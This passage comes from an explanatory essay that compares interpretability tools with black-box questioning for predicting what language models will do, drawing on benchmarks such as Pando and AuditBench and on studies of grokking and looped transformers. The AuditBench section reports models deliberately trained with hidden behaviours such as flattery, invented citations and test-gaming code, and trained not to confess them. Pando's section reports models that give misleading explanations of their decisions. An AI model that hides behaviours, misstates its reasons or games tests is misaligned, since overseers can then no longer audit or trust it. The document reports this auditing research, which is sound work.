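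This is good evidence that the internals carry information that the settings don't. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpreting them, because the five general statistics predict about as well as the head rule. The head rule does have one practical advantage, which is that someone could propose it by thinking about what nesting requires, whereas predicting from the statistics requires first collecting models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is known.

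Training data can be an even stronger predictor. Qin and colleagues also trained their models to repeat statements, and varied the kind of statement. All 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the statements had a clause interrupting the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn sentence. When every statement had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the rule. A researcher who knew about either dataset could have made a good prediction without examining a model's internals. Internal evidence is most useful when the dataset isn't enough to predict the outcome, as happened with some mixtures of statements. Different runs on the same mixture ended up close to 0% or close to 100%, and some swung between the rules throughout training while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

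As with the two adding programs, a tester who thought of trying `())(` could skip all this.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion from their results. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science treat a theory as a tool for making predictions, which can be useful even if the theory doesn't correctly describe what lies behind the observations, whereas realists want the theory to describe what is really there. Li and colleagues treat the claim that a network follows a hierarchical rule as part of a scientific model of its behaviour, and for them it is enough that "we can infer it from its traces". They want to simulate a network, while most circuit research aims to control one. Their view is close to Dennett's account of real patterns.

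Most work on circuits takes the opposite view. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism that looks for the one true algorithm, though the paper favours judging explanations by their usefulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes an explicitly realist definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which a valid mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities inside the model and trace a chain of causes step by step, and a statistical correlation isn't enough.

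The hierarchical heads pass half of this test. They are real components with measurable attention patterns, but the causal chain from them to the answer is missing. The head rule is therefore not a circuit-level account, although it uses information available only by inspecting the components. It also has low faithfulness in the usual sense, because intervening on the heads doesn't have the effect that their association with the rule would suggest.

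The experiments support the narrower claim that a pattern can help predict behaviour without being faithful. It is harder to say whether anyone should rely on such a pattern.

### When conditions change

The main realist objection is that a pattern that doesn't cause the behaviour may stop predicting it when something else changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument against purely pragmatic interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if the test has picked out structure that matters there too. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Knowing why a method works makes it possible to predict which changes would break it.

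Li and colleagues' own ablation is an example of such a change. Spreading attention evenly removes every hierarchical head, so the head rule would predict that the altered model counts. But the models with sign-matching heads moved towards nesting. "Models with hierarchical heads follow the nesting rule" therefore does fairly well on the first criterion for a law-like regularity, since it carries over to unexamined models, but badly on the second, because it wrongly predicts what would happen if someone removed the heads.

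An instrumentalist can reply that most people want to know what an unaltered model will do, though predictive patterns can fail there too. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for equivalents of medical markers such as cholesterol, which helped doctors predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology. Their markers measure the geometry of an image classifier's activations, including roughly how many dimensions the images of one class occupy. Measured only on familiar images, these markers predicted which of two versions of a classifier would do better after a new final layer was trained on unfamiliar kinds of object.

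The markers were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37% of the time. However, the newer version always had the higher familiar accuracy and usually did worse on the new objects. Choosing the older version every time would have been right in 85 comparisons, so the markers were right only seven more times.

Chou and colleagues also tested a different kind of change, adding noise or blur to images of familiar objects. The link between geometry and performance did not hold for these images, and accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor instead. Nothing in the original correlation indicated that it would hold for new objects but fail for noisy images. Realists worry about this kind of failure, and an account of why the markers work might have predicted it.

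Causal evidence can also depend on the inputs researchers used to collect it, so it doesn't automatically solve the problem. The ablation effects in the bracket models changed drastically between familiar and unfamiliar strings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that causal methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports a similar problem with simplified copies of a network, which generally match the original less well on unfamiliar inputs and sometimes handle new cases that the original gets wrong. The realists are right that we need to know why a predictor works, but intervening on familiar inputs is often not enough to find out.

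Applying Li and colleagues' method to a single large model would be difficult for other reasons. They could check how hundreds of similar models behaved on unfamiliar inputs, much as a doctor relies on studies of many other patients to interpret one patient's cholesterol, but nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier model. Li and colleagues also knew in advance which two rules to look for, and they expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger networks.

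## Do circuit methods beat black-box questioning on equal terms?

To read a model's activations, a researcher has to run it on some prompts, and its answers to those prompts are evidence too. Suppose one team runs a model on 500 prompts with a new interpretability tool, and another team asks it 20 questions. If the first team then predicts the model's behaviour better, the tool may have contributed nothing, because that team also saw 480 more answers.

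A fair comparison gives both sides the same queries and answers, and also gives one side the output of the tool being tested. Pando, an April 2026 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, is designed to make this comparison. Their mutual-information bound applies to an ideal investigator, while Pando measures how much a real one gains from current tools. These include circuit tracing, so Pando directly tests whether a circuit-level account helps predict a model's answers.

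### A hidden rule for buying cars

In one of Pando's three scenarios, a model decides whether to buy a car. Each car has ten fields. Five have two possible values: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price.

The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of checks in which each result determines the next. A tree of depth 1 checks one field, as in "buy if the car is used". A tree of depth 3 checks three fields before reaching a decision, and its branches can use different cut-offs for the same numeric field.

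Zhong and colleagues taught these rules to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy on 100,000 examples worded in about 1,000 ways, and kept a copy only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time. They trained the rules into the weights rather than putting them in the prompt, where a tool could simply read them.

They also varied what the model gives as its reasons:

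- **Honest explanations:** the model learns to follow its answer with the real reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used".
- **No explanations:** it learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Misleading explanations:** it gives the answer that its real rule requires, but with a reason from another tree that uses none of the same fields.

The other two scenarios involve choosing films and judging policy violations. With three scenarios, four depths, three kinds of explanation and 20 models for each combination, there are 720 models.

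The test works as follows:

1. Pick 10 of 100 cars at random and record the model's decisions.
2. Run one interpretability tool on the same 10 cars.
3. Give the decisions and the tool's output to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and ask it to write down the rule.
4. Have a second model, GPT-4.1, apply that rule to the other 90 cars.
5. Count how often its predictions match the fine-tuned model's decisions.

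The methods differ only in the tool's output. In the simplest baseline, GPT-5.1 receives only the ten decisions. Another baseline elicits the model's reasons by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

### What the tools report

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input. For each token *t*, it computes

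*score(t) = ‖ ∂(logit of "yes" − logit of "no") / ∂(embedding of t) ‖*

where the embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. A high score means that a small change to those numbers would shift the balance between "yes" and "no" a lot. Adding up the scores of a field's tokens gives a score for the field. Relevance patching (RelP), a method from work on finding circuits, replaces the ordinary gradient calculation with modified rules at some of the network's operations.

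Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature usually comes with a short description written by a language model. Circuit tracing links features like these into a weighted graph that runs from the input tokens to the output. It is the only method in the comparison that produces something like a circuit-level account. The logit lens is simpler. It converts the activations at each layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last.

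One of the cars is a used white 2016 BMW with all-wheel drive, 450 horsepower and a price of $37,259. The model's rule is to buy used cars, so it answers "yes". RelP gives condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and year at 4.80, with colour last at 0.91. The logit lens shows "yes" emerging in the middle layers, but not why. One SAE method selects features described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and "scientific terminology and references". Another version, which keeps only features with car-related descriptions, includes some about condition but gives higher scores to features about BMWs and specific car models. When asked why it answered "yes", the model gives no explanation, because it never learned to give one.

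### Who predicts the other 90 decisions best?

The table shows average accuracy over all three scenarios. The 90% confidence intervals are about two percentage points either way.

| Method | No explanations | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
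| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations are honest, asking it why works best. When they are missing or misleading, the two gradient methods improve on the ten examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs give no improvement, and circuit tracing does slightly worse than the examples alone in two of the three conditions.

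When explanations were misleading, an agent that asked for reasons did worse than one that saw only the decisions. It also wrongly included fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%). The other agents did not do this significantly more often than chance.

Part of the gradient methods' gain may come from making the ten examples easier for GPT-5.1 to use. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the examples, and lets the rest vote. Without any access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, which is about as good as gradient attribution and, in the misleading condition, almost as good as RelP. The program had the advantage of being written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor wouldn't have about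 a real model. Even so, its scores suggest that GPT-5.1 wasn't getting everything it could out of the examples.

### Harder rules and more questions

Finding the right fields is easier than finding the whole rule. The table reports the two separately for models without explanations. The field score is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent names most of the fields in the rule and few others.

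| Depth | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, circuit tracing | Accuracy, RelP | Field score, examples only | Field score, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 79.2% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 65.0% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

RelP's advantage in accuracy is largest at depths 2 and 3. Depth 1 leaves little room for improvement, and at depth 4 every method does only moderately better than guessing. But RelP's advantage in finding fields grows from 6 points at depth 1 to about 23 at depths 3 and 4. A tree of depth 4 uses only four fields but has 15 branching points, and an agent that knows the fields must still work out where the cut-offs are and how the answers combine.

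One depth-3 rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. An improved version of the agent had RelP scores for all three but left out horsepower, concluding that the model buys white cars with front-wheel drive. That conclusion was right 75% of the time.

The tools help most when examples are scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone was about 10 points for models with missing or misleading explanations. The gap narrowed as Zhong and colleagues raised the number of examples towards 50. Someone who can query a model freely can reasonably ask more questions instead of using this kind of internal evidence.

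The ten cars are also selected at random, which puts the questioner at a disadvantage. Someone who could choose the questions might ask about the used BMW and then an otherwise identical new one, and learn immediately that condition matters. Zhong and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive questioning to future work.

### Reading the topic instead of the decision

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was in the hidden rule. Only variation from the last source helps an agent find the rule.

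| Method | Variation due to which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and one of the SAE methods mostly detect what the prompt is about. For that SAE method, descriptions of the selected features mentioned the car's condition an average of 123 times when condition was in the rule and 110 times when it wasn't. They never mentioned colour in either case. An agent can't easily tell whether a feature is active because the car is used or because being used decides the answer.

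This is a convincing explanation for the logit lens and SAEs, but the analysis doesn't include circuit tracing. A traced graph is supposed to show influence on the output, so circuit tracing may have a different problem. To fit the graphs into GPT-5.1's input, Zhong and colleagues had to filter them for features relevant to the fields and cut them to about 200,000 tokens. The useful connections might have been missing from the original graphs, lost in the filtering, or present but too hard for GPT-5.1 to find.

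The results also don't quite support circuit-level accounts. Gradient attribution and RelP need access to the network's internals, but here they produce only a list of which inputs matter, not a circuit. A black-box questioner could get similar information by changing one input field at a time.

### How far do these results reach?

Gemma-2-2B is small, its rules are artificial, and each prompt states all the relevant facts, whereas real models may act on features that nobody has labelled. Zhong and colleagues argue that the test is therefore easy, so tools that fail it are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. That seems fair for SAEs, but less so for circuit tracing, because they tested only one implementation, and its features came from the original Gemma rather than the fine-tuned copies. They tried to reduce this mismatch by mixing general text into the fine-tuning. The SAE method still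 did no better than the examples alone, and they didn't list a result for circuit tracing.

The prompt or the format might also have been at fault. Zhong and colleagues gave an AI coding agent, Claude Code, about 25 hours to improve the method, and it tried 78 versions. The best one beat RelP by only one or two points, and the agent's attempts to use SAE features made things worse. This makes a simple fix for the SAEs less likely, though the agent was mostly trying to improve on gradients.

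It is possible to avoid relying on a language model to interpret the tool's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert each explanation directly into a predictor:

*prediction = constant + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …*

They take the effects from the explanation, fit only the constant, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. As a control, they apply the same smoothing procedure to the model's own outputs instead of to an explanation. The control does worse than every explanation method, so the explanations contribute something.

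Selbæk and Hammer tested methods that describe the effects of input features, not circuits. The best method depended on whether the features were correlated. Partial dependence plots, which average the model's predictions while setting one feature to each of its values, were slightly better for independent features. SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the features, did best on real data with correlated features. Pando's cars clearly don't have the correlations of a real car market, since they include a 563-horsepower Toyota that gets 58 miles per gallon. Pando's ranking of methods might therefore change on more realistic data.

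This work has no comparable procedure for a traced circuit. Someone would have to specify how to calculate an answer from the graph alone, which would be a good test of whether the graph is a complete explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

SAEs had already done poorly in a different comparison, as inputs for probes like those that Huang and colleagues trained to detect errors. Researchers had hoped that SAE features would work better than raw activations, especially when training data were scarce or flawed, because each feature is supposed to correspond to a meaningful concept.

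In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improved results across a large collection of datasets. SAE probes beat the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement overall. The probes also performed poorly when the data changed, which is where a more meaningful description of the activations ought to help most.

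The apparent advantage of SAEs depended heavily on the choice of baseline. SAEs at first looked useful for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but Kantamneni and colleagues then found simple methods that did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly, with early results favouring SAEs until the team looked hard for a strong alternative.

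Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. SAEs did worse than linear probes on the raw activations at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave basic SAE research less priority.

A possible reason is that SAEs often don't find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of a model's features might give probes only a small advantage.

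These are failures of a concept-level method. Linear probes also use internal activations, so the results aren't evidence that black-box questioning works better than looking inside. The failures still matter for circuits because many circuit diagrams use SAE or similar features as nodes, and a diagram can't be more accurate than its nodes.

### Better questions in AuditBench

Pando limits the number of questions, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI investigator question the model much more freely. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and opposing AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to the model, uses one additional tool and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds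 if any guess describes the behaviour.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box:

- **Text completion**, in which the model continues a piece of text outside the chat format, reached 58.0%.
- **User sampling**, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
- **Prefilling**, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's reply, reached 51.6%.

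These figures depend on a helper model that writes many different prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than conversation. The gain came from asking better questions, so a comparison of internal tools needs to control for the quality of the questions.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation prompted the investigator to ask about it. Text completion and prefilling, each used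 with the helper, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it could see. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Something similar could have happened with circuit tracing in Pando, but the AuditBench results don't establish whether it did, because AuditBench had no circuit-tracing tool and its investigators had to identify a behaviour rather than predict individual answers.

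### Behaviours that nobody planted

Both benchmarks use behaviours that researchers added by fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviours that models already had. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 replies.

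They turned such experiments into prediction problems. Claude Opus 4.8 received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It could also use one of three tools that read activations. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed AUC-ROC by −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings tried, and every confidence interval included zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave similar results.

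The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link. Pando found the same gap, with SAE features showing that a field was present but not that it mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the missing link may require access to weights or circuits, which makes this a good opportunity for a circuit-level tool, but they didn't test one. They also excluded activation patching because, they argue, changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the tool is supposed to predict.

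### A public competition on robust reasoning

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder and more practical prediction problem. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renaming the variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typos. They have to predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

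The organisers can generate many versions of a problem because mathematicians have written its solution as a short program with adjustable inputs. Small changes to a problem can greatly affect accuracy. Rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and renaming in another reduced Qwen3.5's from 60% to 20%. The organisers planned to use 150 training problems, 30 secret test problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases.

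The scores available at the start of December 2026 are the organisers' baselines, measured on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the last input token was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties are large, at 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively. The final leaderboard was scheduled for 1 December and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

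Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities and any black-box statistics, so a high score won't necessarily mean that looking inside the model helped. Štefánik and colleagues require a short technical report from each ranked team, which should at least show which entries used a circuit and whether those entries beat the confidence baseline.

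## Can circuits predict failures and changes not yet observed?

Benchmarks such as Pando fix in advance what an investigator has to predict. But a circuit may be more useful for suggesting experiments that nobody had thought of, just as someone who reads the code of the table-based adding program might think to try a three-digit sum. In several published cases, researchers worked out a mechanism, used it to make a new prediction and tested that prediction. A case is more impressive if someone who had seen only the model's outputs would not have made the same prediction.

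### How Claude decides when to start a new line

Many plain-text files, such as old emails and court rulings, have a maximum line width. A language model that continues such a file has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, predicts these line breaks.

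One passage has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so Claude starts a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Claude writes it on the same line.

The mechanism has four main steps:

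1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. Similar heads measure the width of earlier lines.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two. Each one matches the current count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.
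4. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and raise the score of a line break if the word is too long.

Claude represents the character count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, Claude's decision about the line break changed.

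After finding one boundary head, researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. A single head responds in much the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Claude would need more heads to tell these apart. The researchers found several, each most sensitive at a different distance from the edge. Because the prediction was about the model's internals, its success mainly confirms the circuit-level description.

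### A visual illusion for a language model

Gurnee and colleagues also made a more interesting prediction, this one about Claude's behaviour. They looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to the marker "@@". This makes sense in a diff, where the count may need to start from the marker. But "@@" means nothing in ordinary prose, so the finding suggested that it might disrupt the count there.

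Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage, without changing the length of the line, made the heads attend to the marker as well as to the line break and disrupted Claude's prediction of a new line. The marker also distorted Claude's judgement when Claude was asked directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

The control experiment used 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. The more attention a pair drew from the counting heads, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a line break.

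A tester who knew nothing about the heads could have found the illusion by trying all 180 pairs, and the control did turn up disruptive pairs that nobody had predicted. But it's hard to see why a tester would have started inserting stray punctuation into a passage about metals. Knowing about the heads gave the researchers a reason to try "@@" and an explanation of why it worked. They could predict the direction of the effect but not its size. They also needed attention patterns from both diffs and prose, because a diagram based only on line-wrapped prose would not have suggested the experiment.

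### Adding numbers by rotation

The best-known attempt to follow a circuit during training used modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it gets the answer.

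The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b* on a loop of *P* numbers, the score for a candidate answer *c* is a weighted sum of terms of the form

*cos( w(a + b − c) ), where w = 2πk/P*

and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

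On a loop of seven numbers, 5 + 4 equals 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The candidate 2 leaves 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 steps, a full turn, so it scores 1. The candidate 3 leaves six steps and scores 0.62. The table adds a second frequency, at which each step is twice as large.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
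| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more on a loop of 113, where any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network relies on five frequencies.

It never adds *a* and *b* directly. Its embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each input's angle, and the attention heads and MLP combine them using standard identities such as

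*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly. (Some networks solve the same task with a different circular algorithm, the "Pizza" algorithm that *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes.)

### Watching a circuit form

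These networks show grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two measures of what was happening during the delay. Both use the loss, a measure of prediction error.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five important frequencies. It falls as the rotation circuit starts to work by itself.
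- **Excluded loss** removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training examples. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

The network memorised the training examples in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed almost flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution. The circuit had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before the sudden drop in test loss.

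The 2023 grokking result was important, but the researchers could measure the network's earlier stages only after getting the five frequencies from the finished network, so it wasn't a forecast. They also said they could not predict when the jump would happen. Someone who had watched a few similar runs could have guessed that it would come around epoch 10,000 without looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues report that researchers still typically work out progress measures after training and apply them retroactively, and that grokking is still the most complete demonstration of these measures.

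Later work has added to the explanation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides training into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, and *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reproduces the delay in a simulation that starts after memorisation is complete. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with sines and cosines doesn't explain why training should find that method, and tries to derive the method from statistics of the training data. This kind of account comes closer to supporting a forecast because it starts from what researchers know before training.

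### Making a network forget how to add

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, made predictions in advance. They proposed that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and that weight decay favours whichever produces large logits with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a generalising circuit handles new examples with no extra weight. To use made-up numbers, if memorising took one unit of weight per example and generalising took 1,000 units in total, memorising would need less weight below 1,000 examples and generalising would need less above that.

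Varma and colleagues derived two new phenomena from this crossover:

- **Ungrokking:** if a network that has already generalised continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, it should go back to memorising and fail on new examples.
- **Semi-grokking:** near the critical size, the two circuits may both survive, so that the network improves late but only partly.

They observed both, with one semi-grokking network reaching a test accuracy of 83%. In total they reported four novel predictions and confirmed all four.

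Ungrokking is the more convincing of the two predictions. Researchers already knew that networks can lose old skills when they train on new material (catastrophic forgetting). But that wouldn't suggest that removing examples is enough to cause the loss, that the change should be sharp near a particular dataset size, or that the final accuracy shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Semi-grokking was a safer prediction because the theory also allowed for one circuit dominating completely, so never seeing partial improvement wouldn't have refuted it.

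The theory requires only two ways to fit the data, which differ in efficiency and in how quickly the network learns them. Neither prediction depends on sines and cosines. Here, a fairly coarse account of the internals led to better forecasts than the detailed one.

### Why comparison generalises and composition doesn't

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a puzzling difference between two tasks and used circuits to explain it (this is not the team that studied GPT-2 small). The composition task requires a model to chain two facts. If it knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The comparison task requires it to use two people's ages to say who is younger. In both tasks, the model answers without writing out any steps.

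The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts, divided into a larger and a smaller set. During training, the models saw every fact individually, but saw combinations only of facts from the larger set. One test used new combinations of facts from the larger set, and a harder test used combinations of facts from the smaller set.

On the composition task, a model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it scored at most 9.2% on the easier test. It became nearly perfect on that test after about 50 times as much training. On the harder test, it still scored zero after 2 million steps. On the comparison task, the models eventually passed both tests.

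Wang and colleagues traced the circuits by patching activations and by using the logit lens to read intermediate layers. In the composition task, the lower layers look up the first fact and find the "bridge", here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact, so that fact must be stored there too. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if it appears as the second step in some training example, so a fact seen only in isolation is missing from them. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages in parallel, so one copy of each fact is enough.

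This explains the results well, but the researchers already knew the results when they proposed it. The new prediction is that a model whose layers share weights should be able to compose isolated facts, because a fact stored once would be available at both steps. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, and the model did learn to compose isolated facts, although much more slowly than it learned to compose familiar ones.

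Someone could have tried this without tracing a circuit, since transformers that reuse their layers already existed. But the outputs alone gave no particular reason to expect it to work. A larger model or more data would have been more obvious to try, but neither helped on the harder test.

### Testing the architectural change

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), using looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. A four-layer block used twice learned to compose isolated facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation, stayed at zero accuracy however long they trained it. It could often find the bridge for these facts but couldn't complete the second step, as the 2024 circuit implies.

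A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts could handle chains of 19 when the researchers gave it more loops at test time. But too many loops made its answers worse, which the account of where facts are stored doesn't predict.

A stricter test revealed a larger gap in the explanation. Kohli and colleagues had held back 5% of the facts from a single network of invented entities. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two networks of 5,000 facts each, with no entities in common, and trained a looped transformer on combinations from only one. The transformer scored 71.1% on new combinations from that network and 8.3% on combinations from the other.

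The model was finding the right bridge entity almost every time, as the logit lens gave that entity a probability of essentially 1 after the first loop. But the activations that encoded the bridge were poorly aligned with the same entity's input embedding. In the second network, their cosine similarity was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Fu and colleagues suspected that the second loop had trouble using this noisy version of the embedding because the same layers also had to accept clean embeddings in the first loop.

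They tested this by mixing the clean embedding back in between the loops:

*new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × embedding of the most likely bridge*

Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the second network from 8.3% to 25.9%, and setting it to about 0.5 raised accuracy to close to 100% without retraining. A looped transformer built afterwards to pass on both kinds of information reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer training steps.

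This is probably the best example of a circuit leading to a useful change. The 2024 explanation was right about one obstacle, and a second examination of the internals revealed another. The example also shows how a correct prediction can make an explanation look more complete than it is. Someone who saw only the 8.3% could easily have concluded that sharing layers was the wrong idea.

### Can a circuit shorten a proof?

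Testing can rule out failures only on the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and knowing the model's mechanism can make the proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

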